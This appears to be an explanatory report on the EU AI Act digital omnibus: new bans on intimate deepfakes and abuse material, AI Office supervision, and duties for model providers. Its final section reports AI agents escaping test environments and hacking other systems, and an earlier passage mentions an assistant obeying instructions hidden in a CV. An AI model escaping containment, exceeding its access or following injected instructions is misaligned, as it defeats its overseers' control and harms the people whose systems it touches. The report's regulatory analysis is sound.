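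### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The Commission had not proposed any new bans. Spain asked for one on AI that creates realistic intimate or sexual content of identifiable people without their consent, and called it a "red line". It cited the mass spread of such content made with Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. France proposed its own text, which also covered child sexual abuse material. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, while a ban in the AI Act could keep the tools off the market.

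France's draft covered systems "designed to" produce the material, such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs. Spain's draft also covered systems that had this effect, whatever their purpose, so it could cover a general image generator. But Spain's draft applied only where the content caused the person significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Ireland supported a ban covering both kinds of material but called for careful drafting. Slovenia supported Spain's aim and warned against duplicating existing EU law. Belgium also agreed with the aim but did not want a ban to delay the omnibus, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers' opinion. Finland shared the concern about delay and opposed any new ban. The omnibus was later delayed, but the known cause was Annex I, not the ban.

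The final regulation bans both kinds of material and falls between the French and Spanish drafts. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce either. It also may not sell a general system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. A provider that takes adequate measures does not break the law merely because someone gets around them once, but it must respond to misuse it observes or others report.

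People and organisations that use AI systems professionally break the ban only if they set out to create the material it covers. For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Spain's requirement of significant harm is gone, so victims do not have to show damage to their reputation or health. However, the ban does not cover a fake picture of someone in underwear if it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, even without the person's consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

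| Measure | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of exempted systems | Abolish it | Kept, with a shorter form |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage companies | Companies must take supportive measures, without guaranteeing a result |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Wider use where "necessary" | Wider use where "strictly necessary" |
| Overlap with product law | Mainly simpler procedures | Machinery moved to Section B; exceptions possible for Section A; narrower "safety component" |
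| Smaller firms and sandboxes | More relief for SMEs and small mid-caps; an EU-level sandbox | Both adopted; national sandboxes due by 2 August 2027 |
| Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

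## What changed for general-purpose AI models and for safety?

The omnibus barely changed the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models or the dates when those duties apply. The larger change is that when one company makes both a model and a product built on it, the AI Office is now usually the only authority that can enforce the Act against that product.

### The duties that stayed

Chapter V of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models are so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU, a danger the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

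These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. In the final regulation, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU changed other parts of the Act's timetable but kept these dates, as well as the later deadline of 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. The maximum fine for a model provider is still €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as for most other breaches of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that put models on the EU market wherever they are based, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones.

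In its February comments to the Council of the European Union, France proposed limiting the extra duties to fewer models. The Act presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. France wanted to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, arguing that the current figure was out of date and placed heavy obligations on models with no proven systemic risk.

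A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then have fallen outside the presumption, though the Commission could still have designated it individually. The proposal was risky because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a new model below the higher threshold could be more dangerous than an old one above it. The final law keeps 10^25, but the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

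### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75 originally gave the AI Office powers over a system if its provider had also developed the underlying model. Austria argued that this could never include a high-risk system, because a general-purpose system has many uses by definition, while a high-risk system has one specified purpose, such as sorting job applications. The omnibus settles the point by including high-risk systems and making the AI Office exclusively responsible for enforcing the Act against their providers.

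The AI Office also becomes responsible for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. These platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act.

Several governments objected to this transfer of power, while Germany and France were still examining the articles. Estonia wanted the AI Office to act only in cross-border cases. Ireland, where several of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters, wanted it to intervene with platforms only if the national authority had not already acted. The final law contains neither limit.

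Governments had more success with exceptions. The Commission had already left AI in products under EU product law to national authorities, and by February the Cyprus Presidency had added critical infrastructure, such as AI that helps run an electricity grid. Austria and the Netherlands also wanted to keep policing, migration and the courts under national supervision. Austria argued that supervisors get deep access to an organisation's internal processes and data, so those overseeing police and courts must be independent of political bodies, and that the AI Office is not. The Netherlands feared that EU officials could inspect police or court premises. Germany asked for an exception for finance, where specialised supervisors already exist.

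The final law adds exceptions for AI used in the administration of justice and for systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and, where a financial supervisor is already responsible, financial institutions. Apart from the justice exception, these depend on who provides the system, not who uses it. National authorities supervise a system that a police force builds on its own model. But if a company builds the system on its own model and sells it to the police, the AI Office supervises the company, and national authorities supervise only how the police use it. The Netherlands had also asked to protect national powers over AI that decides on public benefits, but the law has no exception for that.

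That division between seller and user addresses much of the Dutch concern. The AI Office supervises a system's users, which the Act calls deployers, only when they are also its provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must assist, much as Poland had proposed.

Poland also warned that a company could avoid the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its product in another. The final law prevents this by covering providers in the same "undertaking". Czechia and Italy had found that word unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead. The omnibus does not define "undertaking", so disputes over joint ventures and partly owned companies are likely.

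The Netherlands also pointed out that if the AI Office decides not to act, a national authority cannot step in, even if it suspects a breach. Under the final law, the national authority still cannot take the case itself, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must reply within four months and explain why if it declines.

### Writing the AI Office's powers into the law

The Commission had proposed to define the AI Office's enforcement powers, including its power to fine, in a later implementing act. An implementing act is a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law, usually after a committee of national officials votes on it. Cyprus instead wrote the powers into the bill, in Articles 75a to 75e of the February draft, but kept an implementing act to "further define" them.

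Estonia objected to what remained, arguing that rules on investigations, court authorisation, fundamental rights and penalties are essential parts of a law, which only the EU legislature may decide. It cited Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty, which concerns delegated rather than implementing acts. Its argument still holds, because an implementing act can only set out how to apply a law and should not create new powers. The Netherlands made the same point about penalties. Germany, by contrast, asked whether so much detail was necessary, since leaving it out of the Act would be more flexible.

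Estonia and the Netherlands got most of what they wanted. The final Articles 75a to 75d set out the powers directly, and implementing acts now cover only procedural matters, such as limitation periods and a company's access to the case file.

The AI Office can start an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can demand information, order a company to provide access to an AI system, inspect and seal business premises, and question staff. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the court checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but it cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is legal. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead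 of issuing a decision against the company.

Austria considered some of this detail harmful. National authorities already have broad powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation, and Austria feared that a separate list would leave the AI Office with weaker ones. It particularly disliked the commitments, because product safety law simply requires companies to correct a fault. The final law gives the AI Office the general powers too, but the Office cannot use them to get around the limits in the new articles. Those articles leave out February's ban on using the powers to obtain material protected by legal or journalistic privilege. A recital requires the AI Office to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives some of the same protection less explicitly.

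The Netherlands also proposed amending Article 101, on fines for model providers, so that the Commission would face the same limits as national authorities. Article 101 did not change, but for AI systems the new Article 75c applies national authorities' limits, including the higher maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a banned use.

The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A company that takes in €10 million a day could pay €500,000 for each day it refuses an inspection. Spain asked why this cap existed when the Act set none for other companies, but the cap stayed.

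### A recruitment assistant under the amended Act

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, uses it to build an assistant that ranks job applicants and answers their questions, and starts selling the assistant in January 2027. Selling it counts as putting the model on the market, so the Chapter V duties apply to the model immediately.

The company's duties for the assistant itself are much lighter at first. The company must follow the Act's bans, make sure applicants are told that they are talking to a machine, and support its staff's AI literacy. It does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, such as testing the training data for bias or designing the assistant so that a recruiter can overrule it.

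By January 2028 the high-risk rules apply to new recruitment systems, but the version already on sale stays exempt until the company significantly changes the system's design. Switching to a newer underlying model could well count as such a change, since it may alter how the assistant ranks people. The company would then have to manage risks, keep records, assess the assistant against the requirements and register it. It would also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority.

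If a smaller firm builds the same assistant on a model it buys from someone else, the firm has the same duties for the assistant, but a national authority supervises it.

| | January 2027 | January 2028, if the design is new or significantly changed | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Chapter V duties | Chapter V duties | AI Office |
| Assistant built on the seller's own model | Bans, transparency, AI literacy | The same, plus the high-risk requirements | AI Office |
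| Assistant built on another company's model | Bans, transparency, AI literacy | The same, plus the high-risk requirements | National authority |
| A supermarket chain that hires with either assistant | Bans, AI literacy | The same, plus duties such as human oversight | National authority |

The third row has exceptions. If the firm's assistant becomes part of LinkedIn, for example, the AI Office takes over, because LinkedIn is a very large online platform. The firm might also become a model provider itself by heavily modifying the model it bought. Germany wanted the Act to treat a firm as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation used for the original training, but the final law contains no such test.

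The firm depends on its supplier for information about the model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The omnibus explicitly adds AI models to this rule and sets fines for breaking it. If a national authority investigating the firm cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

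### Does central supervision make AI safer?

The best argument for the AI Office is that faults in a product often begin in the model. If the recruitment assistant invents qualifications or follows instructions hidden in a CV, an investigator who can examine both the model and the assistant is more likely to find the cause. Few of the 27 member states could quickly build the expertise to do this. Germany was generally sceptical of centralisation, but it wanted the AI Office to oversee systems made by providers of models with systemic risk and acknowledged that this could reduce the burden on national authorities.

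Germany's main objection was that supervision would depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system is. The two recruitment assistants, for example, pose the same risks to applicants but would be supervised differently. The penalties can differ too. The AI Office can fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including the AI literacy duty, which is not on the Act's main list of finable offences. For the firm that bought its model, a fine for the same breach would depend on national law.

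The Netherlands added that the AI Office may lack knowledge of the fields in which people use these systems. An expert in language models, for example, may not know how employers discriminate. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and borrow staff from national authorities that agree, which helps if it has the funding.

The AI Office's resources are the weakest part of the arrangement. Poland warned that the office would need the same level of technical equipment and staff as specialised agencies. In response, Parliament and the Council added a paragraph requiring "adequate resources", but made it subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff. Fines go into the general EU budget, and although the AI Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, this does not pay for routine checks on companies that may be complying.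 Its workload will grow as more companies build products on their own models.

For the most severe risks, the duties on general-purpose models largely make up for the delay to the high-risk rules. Providers must already assess whether a model with systemic risk could, for example, help someone carry out a major cyberattack, and the omnibus did not postpone this duty. But a model can pass such an assessment and still rank older applicants unfairly when used in a hiring tool. The high-risk requirements address that kind of harm, so the delay mainly affects people whose applications, exams or loans AI helps to decide.

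### Codes of practice without formal approval

Providers can use a code of practice to show that they meet their Chapter V duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind every provider. The omnibus removes the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

Parliament and the Council reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect. A company that follows a code is not presumed to comply with the law, as it would be if it followed a harmonised standard. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion and publish the result. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

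France opposed the change, both for these codes and for those on marking AI-generated content. An implementing act would have given national officials a vote, whereas the AI Board only gives an opinion. France said only a vote guaranteed that member states had effective control over measures with such wide consequences. It also argued that involving governments early would simplify the process by preventing differing interpretations and later revisions.

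France was right that governments lose influence, and the models covered by these codes include the most powerful ones. But a vote could have slowed updates to a code in a field where testing methods change within months. The Commission can still go further and impose common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate, and national officials would vote on those rules.

### The research exemption and the first enforcement cases

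Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions.

Germany asked to widen both research exemptions. Its wording for Article 2(6) dropped the condition that developers must have made the system specifically for research, so a laboratory could have used an adapted commercial model under the exemption. For Article 2(8), it added "testing under real world conditions" to the exempt activities. It also wanted the law to clarify that researchers do not put a general-purpose model on the market by publishing it as open source. The final law changes neither paragraph and does not include the open-source clarification.

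The limits of Article 2(8) soon mattered. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American developers of the Claude and GPT models, had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

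Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported. That argument is weaker if the agents ran on a model already on the market, because the exemption is for work done before release. The exemption excludes real-world tests, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines them as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that escapes from a simulation by accident does not fit that description well.

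Germany's wording would have strengthened the companies' case by also exempting real-world tests. Even under the existing text, reading the exemption broadly would leave a serious gap, because an unreleased model can damage other people's computers as easily as a released one.
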